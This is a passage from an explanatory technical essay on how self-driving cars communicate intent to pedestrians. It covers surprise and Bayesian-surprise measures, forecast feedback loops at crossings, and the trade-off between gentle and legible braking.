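Signs and light bands do little for people who cannot see them. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with impaired vision preferred clear speech to other kinds of message. That preference doesn't show that speech makes crossing safer. Speech would also raise the problem of several cars in a new form, because a blind pedestrian who hears "safe to cross" from one car in a line of traffic also needs to know which car it came from and whether the next lane has stopped. Early braking doesn't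 solve this unless she can hear it.

If a car stops for one pedestrian and displays "Walk", another pedestrian farther along the kerb may think the sign is meant for her, even though the software may not have detected her.

### Measuring surprise

*Surprise* measures how far behaviour departs from what an observer expected. One common formula is

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{what the observer knew})$$

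Surprise is measured in bits. If a pedestrian gives a car a 50% chance of driving on and it does, her surprise is 1 bit. If she gives it a 5% chance and it drives on, her surprise is 4.3 bits. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so engineers can't calculate her surprise without an estimate of what she expected.

In the model from Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), a movement's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, so surprise rises in step with cost. They limit exaggeration by capping the cost, which also caps surprise. The abstract describes the cap as keeping the movement from becoming "too surprising or unpredictable to the observer".

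Surprising behaviour may still tell an observer very little. At the crossing, the pedestrian should expect the first car to brake early half the time, which makes its braking worth 1 bit of surprise. She should expect the second car to brake late 45% of the time, which makes its braking worth 1.15 bits. Late braking is slightly more surprising, yet it hardly changes her mind. A second measure, *Bayesian surprise*, captures the change in belief:

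$$\sum_G P(G \mid \text{seen}) \,\log_2 \frac{P(G \mid \text{seen})}{P(G)}$$

This is 0.28 bits for early braking and 0.009 bits for late braking, about thirty times less. A developer who wants cars that startle nobody would try to keep the first measure low. One who wants the car's intention to be clear early would want the second to be high, provided the belief moves towards the truth.

The first formula is nearly the same as the negative log-likelihood that engineers use to score forecasts, which differs only in the base of the logarithm and in using a density instead of a probability. Engineers could therefore take a forecasting model trained on human traffic, use it to forecast the self-driving car's behavior from the pedestrian's position, and look for moments when the car did something the model had rated unlikely. A high value, which counts against the model in an accuracy test, would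 here count against the car's driving.

The result would depend on how well the model represents a real observer. A model that receives lidar tracks and a detailed map might assign a high probability to a manoeuvre that would surprise a person on the pavement. Researchers could test the score in traffic by checking whether drivers behind the car brake harder, or pedestrians step back more often, when the calculated surprise is high.

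### Forecasting someone who is watching the car

The pedestrian's next move depends on what she expects the car to do, and the car's plan depends on what its software forecasts that she will do. Suppose she steps out with a probability of 0.9 if she is at least 70% sure that the car will yield, and otherwise with a probability of 0.1. The car brakes early if its forecast gives her at least a 50% chance of stepping out. Using the early-braking figures from the table, the encounter can go two ways:

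| | The software first forecasts that she will cross | The software first forecasts that she will wait |
|---|---|---|
| Initial forecast of her stepping out | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The car | Brakes early | Keeps its speed |
| Her belief that it will yield | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Actual chance that she steps out | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although they describe the same person at the same kerb, because the car's driving makes each one come true. A recording of the second encounter would show a pedestrian who waited, and the software would get full marks on a benchmark for forecasting that. The recording would not show that she wanted to cross and would have crossed if the car had braked.

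Tran and colleagues found the same problem with fixed recordings, but here the pedestrian's reading of the car connects the forecast to the outcome. Software can deal with this problem only if it represents her response. Rahmani and colleagues describe single-agent methods that treat other road users as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed or modelled separately. Such a method may be unable to represent that she is waiting because of the car. Software that forecasts her response to each possible plan can compare "brake early, and she will probably cross" with "keep going, and she will probably wait". It then needs a rule about whose time matters, or who has the right of way, to choose between them.

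The loop can also fail after the car begins to brake. Suppose the pedestrian is still unsure and stays where she is. The software treats her stillness as evidence that she doesn't want to cross, lowers its estimate of the probability that she will, and releases the brakes. If she has just decided that the car was slowing for her, she steps out as it speeds up. Each has responded reasonably to what the other was doing a second earlier. A planner could reduce this risk by continuing to yield once the car has visibly slowed for someone, even if the forecast changes.

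Pedestrians will also learn how self-driving cars behave. If the cars nearly always yield, people who recognise one may start by assuming a 0.95 probability that it will yield, instead of 0.5, and step out after it has braked only slightly. The car would then have to yield even more often, and an encounter in which it could not stop would be more dangerous.

### When a smooth plan is hard to read

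Motion planners usually look for short, efficient movements. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) says these can leave an observer who doesn't know the goal unable to work it out in time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) says a straight path to one of two neighbouring targets is efficient but ambiguous. Efficiency and legibility conflict only when several explanations fit what the observer sees.

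Slowing down for a pedestrian is often such a case. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 40 m from a crossing, and has to take at least five seconds to get there so that a pedestrian can cross first. It has at least two ways to do this:

- It can brake very gently, at 0.8 m/s², all the way. It arrives after exactly five seconds, still moving at 6 m/s, and its passengers barely notice.
- It can brake at 2 m/s² for a second and a half and then hold a steady 7 m/s. It arrives 0.4 seconds later.

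After 1.5 seconds, the first car is still travelling at 8.8 m/s and the second at 7 m/s. The pedestrian has to decide whether to cross at about this point, and she could easily miss a 12% drop in the speed of a car more than 25 m away. If she misses it, she waits, and the car has slowed down unnecessarily. The gentle plan is more comfortable and, in theory, slightly quicker, but it works only if she already expects the car to yield.

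The firmer braking is also less comfortable for passengers, and it may seem abrupt to a driver following closely, who might not be able to see the pedestrian and so would have no reason to expect it. The same movement can therefore be legible to one observer and surprising to another. The usual driving scores are based partly on comfort and progress, so the gentle plan would score higher unless the simulated pedestrians decided whether to cross by watching the car.

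A planner wouldn't need to brake this way everywhere. On an empty road, nobody is trying to predict what the car will do, and at a red light the reason for braking is obvious. The extra 0.4 seconds helps most when someone is waiting at the kerb and an approaching car could be slowing for any of several reasons.
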